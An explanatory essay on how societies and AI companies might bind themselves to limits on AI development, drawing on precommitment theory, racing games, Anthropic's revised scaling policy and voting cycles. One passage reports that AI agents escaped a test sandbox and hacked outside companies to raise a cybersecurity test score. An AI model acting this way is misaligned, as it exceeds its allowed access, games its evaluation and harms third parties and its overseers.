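# How Societies Can Bind Themselves in Governing Artificial Intelligence

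## What does it mean for a society to bind itself?

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make one of your own later choices impossible or difficult. A person can do this by putting savings where they are hard to withdraw, and a government does it, at least on one common reading, by adopting a constitution or signing a treaty. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers the laws, institutions and agreements by which a society limits its own future development and use of AI, knowing that it may later want to drop the limit.

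The usual model for self-binding is an episode in the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them in advance to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He begs, and they row on. For this to work, Ulysses has to foresee his own change of mind, and he needs a crew who will follow his earlier order over his later one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is fair, since both orders come from their captain. Spinoza gives a partial answer in a passage that the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) quotes at length in his own *Ulysses Unbound*, where he points out that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards. Those thanks may settle the question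 for a short voyage, but a society that limits a technology for decades may never reach a point at which everyone agrees that the original decision was right.

Two economists developed theories of this in the same year. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the mast scene as his epigraph and asked why a rational person would ever need protection from himself. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered opponents and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says he will go no higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in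 total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so the buyer gains by having made every higher price worse for himself.

*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) distinguishes strategic precommitment, as in the case of the house buyer, from nonstrategic precommitment, as in the case of Ulysses. The buyer's precommitment works by changing the seller's expectations, so it is useless unless the seller knows about it. Ulysses's precommitment didn't need to change anyone else's expectations to get him past the Sirens.

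### Removing an option and raising its price

Strotz wrote that a person can precommit either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) adds that people also delay their access to an option, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Strotz's distinction between removing an option and penalizing its use matters most for law and politics.

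Ropes take an option away. Schelling's essay describes another way to do this: two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness. The house buyer's bet leaves the option open but attaches a financial penalty to it, and Schelling noticed that the penalty can be removed. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. The buyer has moved the negotiation to another person, hoping that person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

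Most legal limits discourage an act without making it impossible. A statute punishes the forbidden act, but a later legislature can repeal the statute if it has the time and the votes. A constitutional clause is harder to repeal, sometimes much harder. Societies rarely remove an option entirely, and when they do, it is usually because someone has destroyed the thing it requires or nobody has built it.

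Removal is not always the better device. Strotz thought people precommit so little because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will arise. They therefore make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them. A society deciding about AI is very uncertain about both its future wants and its future opportunities.

### A plan that fails on schedule

An agent needs a device in Strotz's sense when its preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that it prefers one course when planning and another when the time comes to act. For example, an agent might count anything immediate at full value and everything else at half. Suppose an action will bring a gain of 6, followed later by a harm of 10. While both are in the future, the agent compares 3 with 5 and decides to abstain. When the time comes to act, the gain is immediate and counts as 6, while the harm is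 still in the future and counts as 5. The agent now gives in, even though it has learned nothing new and neither the gain nor the harm has changed size.

A penalty imposed at the moment of action must exceed 1 to make the agent abstain. If the penalty comes later, the agent halves it too, so it must exceed 2, which is one reason to doubt punishments that come years after the offence. A penalty that is large enough today may also be too small later. If the gain grows from 6 to 9, the planning agent still wants to abstain (4.5 against 5), but at the moment of choice it compares 9 with 5, and an immediate penalty must now exceed 4 to stop it. An agent that had removed the option would abstain however large the gain became. But it would also have to forgo the gain if the harm turned out to be 4 instead of 10, in which case even the planning agent would have wanted the gain.

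Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. Suppose instead that the agent halves value for each year of delay, and that the harm comes one year after the gain. A year ahead, it weighs a gain of 3 against a harm of 2.5, and at the moment of choice, 6 against 5. It takes the gain both times, so although it is short-sighted, it never departs from its plan and has no reason to bind itself. Strotz proved this more generally. If a person at date τ weights a satisfaction at date t by a factor λ(t − τ), which depends only on the delay, then the person will stick to the original plan only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, meaning a constant rate of discount. Any other pattern can lead the person to revise a plan even when everything has gone as expected. A society that consistently gives little weight to the distant future in its AI policy may therefore be making a bad choice, but this is a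 different problem from abandoning its own plans, and self-binding does not fix it.

People who expect to abandon a plan, and have no way to bind themselves to it, can choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. A government that expects its successors to repeal a strict limit on AI within a year might instead pass a looser one that they will leave in place.

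### When the agent is a society

A society's decisions can also reverse, for reasons unrelated to discounting, even though it has no single mind whose preferences could reverse in this way. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a political party that settles its policies by majority vote. In March it votes not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on everything else. Suppose the party has three members. One wants low taxes, more defence and cuts elsewhere. Another wants low taxes, less defence and more spending elsewhere. The third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both defence and everything else. Each member is consistent and nobody has given in to temptation, yet by two votes to one each time, the party has promised more spending on everything and no new taxes to pay for it.

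The same pattern could arise over AI. One majority in a parliament might favour a limit on development, another might insist on military parity with a rival, and a third might hold that parity is impossible under the limit. No member need hold all three views. Pettit's conclusion is that a group with a purpose must often let its earlier judgements override what a majority wants today, because otherwise no one can take it seriously as a group with a purpose. (Formal results on voting show that this is no quirk of the example.)

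Inconsistency of this sort is not in itself weakness of will, or akrasia, which philosophers define as acting against one's own judgement. Pettit's *Akrasia, collective and individual* works out when a group can be akratic. On his account, an agent is akratic when its own beliefs, judgements or intentions call for a certain response and it fails to respond that way, even though conditions are normal and the response is feasible. A crowd cannot be akratic, nor can a sum of individual opinions, because collective akrasia requires what Pettit calls an integration, a group organised so that it forms judgements as a group and can hold itself to them. He describes akrasia in such a group as "a sort of constitutional disorder", in which the group falls short of the unity it claims when it presents itself as an agent.

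Hernandez Flowerman, in *Weakness of Political Will*, applies the idea to climate policy in the United States. She counts bodies such as the Senate, the Supreme Court and the government as a whole as agents, because they outlast their members and have procedures for deciding. She does not count "the people", who have no such procedure. So when a 2019 Pew Research Center survey found that most Americans thought their country was doing too little about climate change, their opinion did not by itself amount to a political will that the country then failed to act on. In her view, the breakdown happens somewhere in the process that should turn opinions and intentions into policy. By the same reasoning, a poll in favour of slowing AI down is not yet a decision to slow it down. Some institution has to make that decision before the society can be weak-willed about it or use a commitment device to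 protect it.

The harder objection is that a society said to bind itself may really be some people binding others. Elster's early work treated constitutions as a people's way of guarding against its own foreseeable bad decisions, much as Spinoza had described kings who instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Elster (2000) says in its *Preface and Acknowledgments* that he changed his mind because of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and adds that Ulysses not only tied himself up but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

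Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income and then dies, leaving the next brother in charge. The brother in charge can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can spend heavily on his favourites while he has the chance. In this comparison, the trust looks more like one brother's control over the others than like self-control. A constitutional limit on AI would similarly bind citizens who never voted for it, and the democratic objection to binding successors starts from this problem.

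How damaging this is depends on who the self is supposed to be. If it is the legislature or the state, which Pettit treats as an agent that survives a complete change of members, then a parliament that ties the hands of the next parliament is binding itself. If it is the particular people who vote, then they are mostly binding others, both the minority who disagree with them now and the majority who may disagree later. Both descriptions can be true of one law. But Seip's remark is a useful check on any AI law that its makers present as self-restraint. A government that caps what private companies may develop but exempts its own military laboratories is binding the companies and leaving itself free to develop the same systems.

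### Temptation and rivalry

A limit on AI can collapse through temptation over time or through rivalry. In the first case, described above, a society chooses a limit but breaks it when the gains from breaking it are near. This could happen even in a world with only one country. Rivalry requires at least two countries, each of which would be content to keep the limit if the others did but abandons it because the others may not.

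Schelling described the structure with a game between two players, North and East. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. But whenever one holds back, the other does better by cheating, and each knows this, so both cheat, whether out of greed or in self-defence. Both still prefer mutual restraint, but they lack a way to make a promise that the other can rely on. Schelling thought such promises necessary "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat".

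A commitment that protects a society from its own temptation can fail to reduce rivalry with other societies, or make it worse. A country that writes a cap on AI development into a constitution nobody can amend has guarded against its own future weakness about as thoroughly as a country can. But its rival now knows that it will hold back whatever happens, and in Schelling's game a player who is certain of the other's restraint gains most by cheating. The useful promise to make to a rival is to refrain for as long as the rival does. However, a government that has grown tired of the limit can then escape it by finding, or merely alleging, that the other side has broken it.

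A treaty can protect each party from the other's cheating, but not from a temptation they share. Schelling observed that a promise is made to the other party in a bargain, who can always waive it, whereas a bet with an outsider holds only if the other party cannot cancel it. Suppose two states promise each other not to build some kind of AI system, and a few years later both governments want it. They can agree to release each other. When a government drops a limit, it therefore matters whether it did so because it feared a rival was cheating or because it wanted to break the limit itself. Better inspection of the rival's laboratories will not help in the second case.

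### What restraint on AI can mean

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, not from rules someone wrote by hand. A frontier model is among the most capable models of its time. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A society can apply restraints at several points.

A society can ban certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens for their trustworthiness. Such a ban only attaches a penalty to the use, because the capable model still exists and someone need only decide to break the rule. A society can also reserve some decisions for humans, for instance by requiring that a person authorise any use of nuclear weapons or pass every criminal sentence. Such a decision may come in an emergency, when handing it to a faster machine looks most attractive, especially if an opponent's machines already decide faster. The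 requirement can also fail less visibly, when an official formally complies but approves every recommendation within seconds without judging it.

Limits on the pace or scale of development, such as pauses, licences for new frontier models and caps on training compute, apply earlier. They come closest to removing an option, because nobody can misuse a model that nobody has trained. For the same reason, they give up the most if the danger proves smaller than people feared. Schelling's essay helps explain the appeal of capping compute. He noted that parties to a bargain often cannot observe what they care about and have to write their agreement around something they can observe, as a firm pays its salesmen by sales because it cannot measure effort. Compute similarly stands in for what people worry about, which is what the model can do and is harder to measure. But developers keep learning to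 get more ability out of the same amount of compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models over time. Someone has to keep lowering it, and each revision reopens the decision that the cap's makers wanted to settle.

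## Why does AI development continue when many of those leading it want to slow down?

In 2026, many heads of leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down or might soon have to, but their companies kept developing AI. A developer can have good reason not to slow down first, even if it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. Insincerity would also explain why the companies continued, and some critics suspect it.

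### From a staff petition to a White House accord

Three disclosures had unsettled the industry by the summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

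A week later, on 28 July, employees of several rival companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

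The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signatories were a small share of staff, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, which was easy to do because it obliged nobody to act.

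Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the work of building the next AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

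Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to admitting the evaluators, but made no such commitment about its speed. Amodei also said that democracies could slow down on their own only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

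Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts that the heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman followed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected instead that Amodei's company was winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace.

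ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's pushback among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive. On 29 September, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, on terms that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These terms cover how a company supervises its work but don't address how fast it proceeds. The White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

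Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that it did not need a new law before acting on safety.

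This partly answers Sacks's dare. Six weeks is a significant loss when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But in September he wanted companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and in November those limits were still a proposal, now addressed to legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

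### Why holding back alone does not pay

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The last column adds a 0.3 probability, if at least one developer races, of a catastrophe that would reduce each developer's payoff by 10.

| Choices | Payoffs to A and B, no catastrophe | Payoffs to A and B, catastrophe possible |
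|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 5 and 0 | 2 and −3 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 and 5 | −3 and 2 |
| Both race | 1 and 1 | −2 and −2 |

Without the catastrophe, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. This is Schelling's game between North and East with numbers added, and game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma.

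If anyone races, the possible catastrophe lowers both developers' payoffs by an expected 3 (0.3 × 10). The lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a developer who is sure that the other will hold back now wants to hold back as well. But one who expects the other to race still does better by racing, with −2 against −3, because the danger is there either way. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, which makes this an assurance game. The developers no longer want to cheat each other, but they lack confidence that the other will hold back.

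How much confidence they need depends on p, the probability they assign to the catastrophe. If r is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, then with the payoffs above, A should hold back when r is greater than 1/(10p − 1). That threshold is 1/2 at p = 0.3 and 2/3 at p = 0.25. At p = 0.2, even certainty that B will hold back only makes A indifferent, because racing alone has an expected payoff of 5 − 10p = 3, the same as restraint. Below 0.2, A races even if B is certain to hold back.

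The more rivals A has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. If A has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 85% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 44%. If a single racer can cause the danger, that would not be enough at p = 0.3.

Two developers may also disagree about p. Suppose A puts it at 0.3 and B at 0.1. A would join a mutual slowdown, but B sees an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A races too. Because the developers disagree about the size of the risk, they also disagree about which game they are playing, and promises alone cannot settle that. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes reacting to the staff statement, describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. With the payoffs used here, that division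 falls close to the threshold. But the threshold depends on the stakes, and if the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, restraint would become stable at a probability of just 0.02.

The table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1, a developer would do better to hold back even if its rival were sure to race. Amodei argues instead that a careful company in the lead makes AI safer overall, because rivals copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers, although he grants that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic, by racing on both capability and safety, leads others to do the same, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are still inadequate. Their disagreement matters for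 whether restraint by one company does any good, and there is little evidence that could settle it.

Treating the decision as a single choice is a simplification. Developers who interact repeatedly and can detect what the others do have more ways to sustain restraint.

### How a close race erodes safety

Real developers also decide how much care to take while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gave an early formal account of this. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins)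 to 1 (a rival's safe victory is no better than a disaster).

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Overtaking is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the follower cuts. The leader can therefore go no higher than 0.4, the point at which overtaking stops being worthwhile, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity (e = 1), the same lead would give an 80% chance of disaster. With an e of 0.2 or less, the leader could be perfectly safe without being overtaken.

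The danger in the model thus comes from narrow leads and from how much each team minds losing. More teams can increase it and, more surprisingly, so can more information. In one case, two completely hostile teams each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so disaster follows two times in three. This is some reason for caution about publishing how close competitors are. It is a weaker objection to outside evaluators who check whether a company has kept a promise, because the teams in the model cannot make promises.

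Later researchers questioned whether developers have to take the payoffs as given. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies become more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less by being the only one to hold back, gain less by being the only one to race, and suffer more if everyone races. A shared fear of catastrophe affects the last two. Trust is separate, and the companies have mostly tried to earn it with published promises.

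### What a company's promise is worth

Anthropic made the best known of these promises in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised not to proceed without them, whatever its competitors did. The October 2024 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

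Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that independence. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The reason it gives is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected this situation, which it says had not yet arisen.

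In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards required at the highest levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

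The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no one else will soon have a comparable highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will hold back until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Both promises fit the models above, since a developer with a large lead can be careful without falling behind, and one whose rivals are careful risks less by being careful too. But neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or hard to assess. This is the most dangerous situation, and it may well be the usual one, given Amodei's own account of how close the American companies are.

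The old promise was a weak commitment device because Anthropic could release itself from it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. No outsider could have blocked a change, or collected a forfeit for it as the third party could from Schelling's house buyer. A smaller revision shows how easily the company can change its own rules. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said the threats in question did not call for such protection, which may be correct, but it made that decision itself.

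Only Anthropic's reputation was still at stake. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the revision by saying the company needed flexibility more than it needed to tie itself to the mast. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also defends the revision, but admits that people had easily got the impression that the company had tied itself in this way, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them that way more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, and some that no such promise from any AI company was worth anything.

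That last judgement is too harsh. While the promise lasted, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. The promise influenced behaviour while compliance was manageable. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped a valuable training run, because Anthropic rewrote it before that was tested.

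OpenAI's policy raises a related doubt about who decides when to pause. The company pledges to pause development if a model reaches a level of risk it calls "critical". According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that line, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. When a company decides for itself whether its conditions for pausing have been met, it can avoid breaking its promise by never finding that they have.

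Later in 2026, nine months after it gave up its unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks without having promised to. The delay is better evidence of its intentions than the old policy was, because Anthropic sacrificed something by delaying. But Anthropic can end such a delay or decline to repeat it whenever it likes, and a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

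## Can a majority commit itself in advance?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. A government that promises to limit AI can usually do the same, because it can change its own rules. It may have good reason to give up that power, even if it trusts its own judgement and expects its successors to share its aims. It is harder to say whether voters can agree on a rule to replace that power.

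### Why a government gains from rules it cannot revise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard argument, with a flood plain as one of its examples. Suppose a society would prefer that nobody live on the plain, but would build dams and levees to protect any houses built there. A government that always does what is best in the circumstances will leave the plain unprotected while it is empty and protect it once people have moved in. People foresee this, so they build. The government ends up paying for dams it never wanted, although it made the best available choice at every point. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this, and so would a credible promise never to build dams.

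Unlike the time inconsistency Strotz studied, this kind arises because other people act on what they expect the government to do later. It can occur even when the government's aims never change and it gives the future its proper weight, and policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", in Kydland and Prescott's words. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because it can happen even in a society of identical households with nothing to disagree about.

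The same could easily happen in AI policy. Suppose a government announces that it will withdraw any AI system that turns out to be unsafe. Once hospitals and banks depend on a system, withdrawing it may cost more than keeping it and paying for safeguards. Developers who foresee this have less reason to make a system safe before selling it, and more reason to make customers depend on it quickly.

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment is u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. The government can lower unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expected. Suppose λ is 1 and the government wants to make 4u + x²/2 as small as possible. Once people have formed their expectations, raising inflation reduces the first term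 at a rate of 4 and increases the second at a rate of x, so the government chooses x = 4. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% inflation from the start, and unemployment stays at u*. If the government had no power to create inflation, unemployment would be the same and prices would be stable.

Their remedy was to choose simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and to make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. People would then have time to adjust, so a legislature would gain little by trying to surprise them. A similar delay on loosening an AI limit would give companies less reason to build first and hope the limit is loosened later. It would also leave a mistaken limit in force for two years, which is a long time in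 AI development.

All of this takes for granted a social objective that everyone has agreed on. Voters deciding about AI have no such thing.

### When every plan loses to another

In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) asked what happens when voters who want different things can bind themselves before a series of votes. Their example is a legislature considering a moderate reform that may lead to a radical one. The payoffs below are theirs, but the AI story is invented.

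A country is deciding whether to start a national programme to build a very capable AI system. Its voters fall into three groups of equal size. Investors profit if the programme runs and lose heavily if voters halt it. Consumers gain either way, but if the system proves dangerous, they gain more from a halt. The third group, workers whose jobs the system would take, loses if the programme runs but gains a little if a danger is found and voters halt it, because stricter rules on automation would follow. Once the programme has started, tests have a 0.5 probability of finding a danger. If they find one, voters decide whether to halt the programme.

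| | Investors | Consumers | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan: start and never halt | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Outcome: tests find a danger and voters halt | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan: start, and halt if tests find a danger (expected payoff) | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without any commitment, voters anticipate how later votes will go. If tests found a danger, consumers and workers would vote to halt. Starting the programme therefore means accepting the plan in the last row, which gives investors and workers an expected loss of 0.5 each. Those two groups vote against starting, for opposite reasons, so the programme does not begin.

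Suppose the voters can bind themselves first. Investors propose a law under which the programme starts and never halts. Consumers also prefer this to doing nothing (2 against 0), so it has a majority. But workers can propose a different law, which starts the programme and requires a halt if tests find a danger. Consumers prefer this to the investors' law (2.5 against 2), and so do workers (−0.5 against −2), so it wins. Investors can then propose never starting the programme, which both they and workers prefer to the workers' law. That proposal also wins, and the voters are back to doing nothing.

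Each plan loses to one of the others by two groups to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. If voters compare the plans two at a time and always back the one they prefer, the plan introduced last wins, so the result depends on who sets the order. The plan of never starting can win even though it has the lowest total payoff (0, against 1 and 1.5 for the others).

The cycle can prevent a commitment even to a plan that everyone prefers to the status quo. Roessler and colleagues describe a variant in a footnote that adds another option after the start, which gives every group 0.5. In the AI story, this might be a small, closely supervised programme. All three groups prefer it to never starting. But investors and consumers would rather run the full programme, so a commitment to the small one loses to a commitment never to halt, and the cycle continues.

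Their theorem shows that the example is typical. It covers any finite series of yes-or-no decisions made by simple majority, including decisions that depend on chance events along the way. A plan specifies what to do at each vote in every circumstance that could arise. Let Z be the plan that voters would in effect follow without commitment, deciding each question as it came up and foreseeing the later votes. If some other plan Y would beat Z, then Y and Z both belong to a Condorcet cycle, so a vote on whether to bind is inconclusive. If one plan beats all the others, it leads to the same outcomes as Z, so the vote is unnecessary.

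The proof works backwards from the last vote. If a plan Y differs from Z, there is a last vote at which they differ. After that vote the two plans are identical, so Z's choice there is what a majority would want at that point. If Y is revised to make the same choice, a majority will prefer the revised plan to the original. The same step can be repeated for the next latest difference, and so on back to the beginning. Each revision beats the one before it, and the final revision is Z, so if Y also beats Z, majority preferences form a cycle. In the AI example, Y is the plan never to halt. Revising the vote on the danger turns Y into the plan to halt if tests find a danger, which consumers and workers prefer. Revising the vote on starting turns that into never starting, which investors and workers prefer. Never starting is Z, and it loses to Y.

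Cycles arise only in some cases. In the example, investors support starting the programme if the chance of finding a danger is at most 1/3, and workers support it if the chance is at least 2/3. When the chance is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the plan to halt in case of danger beats both alternatives, and voters would follow it without binding themselves. A majority would prefer a commitment to what happens without one only when the chance is between those values, but there the voters have no way to settle on it because their majority preferences cycle.

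### Who decides at the binding stage

The proof assumes that majorities have what Roessler and colleagues call power consistency. Under this condition, any group that could win a particular decision when it arose could also win an initial comparison between two plans that differ only in that decision. This holds when the same people, with the same preferences and the same voting rule, decide at both stages. It can also hold under rules other than majority rule, so requiring a supermajority does not break the cycle if the same supermajority applies at both stages.

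Handing the later decision to experts does not necessarily help either. In a 2015 draft, Roessler and colleagues based their example on a new metro line in Rome, where digging might uncover ancient ruins and an archaeological body might have the power to preserve them. If that body also decides between plans that differ only in what happens to the ruins, the cycle returns. An independent AI regulator with the power to halt a dangerous programme would be in the same position as the archaeological body.

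Commitment can help whenever power consistency fails. Roessler and colleagues proved that in every such case, there are some preferences for which one plan beats every other, including what voters would have done without binding themselves. Time inconsistency is the simplest case. Suppose every voter is like the agent described earlier who plans to abstain and then gives in. All of them would vote for a binding rule today and vote to repeal it when the time comes. Today's vote is decisive because their future selves take no part in it.

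Power can also shift between people. In a variant of the AI example, the chance of finding a danger is 0.8, and investors will by then be rich enough to block any halt. Without a commitment, investors and consumers start the programme and it never stops, which gives investors 1, consumers 2 and workers −2. A binding plan to halt in case of danger gives expected payoffs of −1.4 to investors, 2.8 to consumers and 0.4 to workers. Consumers and workers prefer this plan to both others, so it wins a majority against each. This is perhaps the best argument for legislating early about an industry whose political influence is growing. But the result depends on the chance of finding a danger. If it were 0.5, the same shift in power would leave the three plans in a cycle.

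In that example, consumers and workers are binding investors. Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others nearly follows from the theorem, except that the "others" can include one's own later self. It also suggests that if a commitment works by taking a decision away from people, they will have good reason to resist and try to get it back. Roessler and colleagues expect later generations to try to renege on rules they had no part in choosing.

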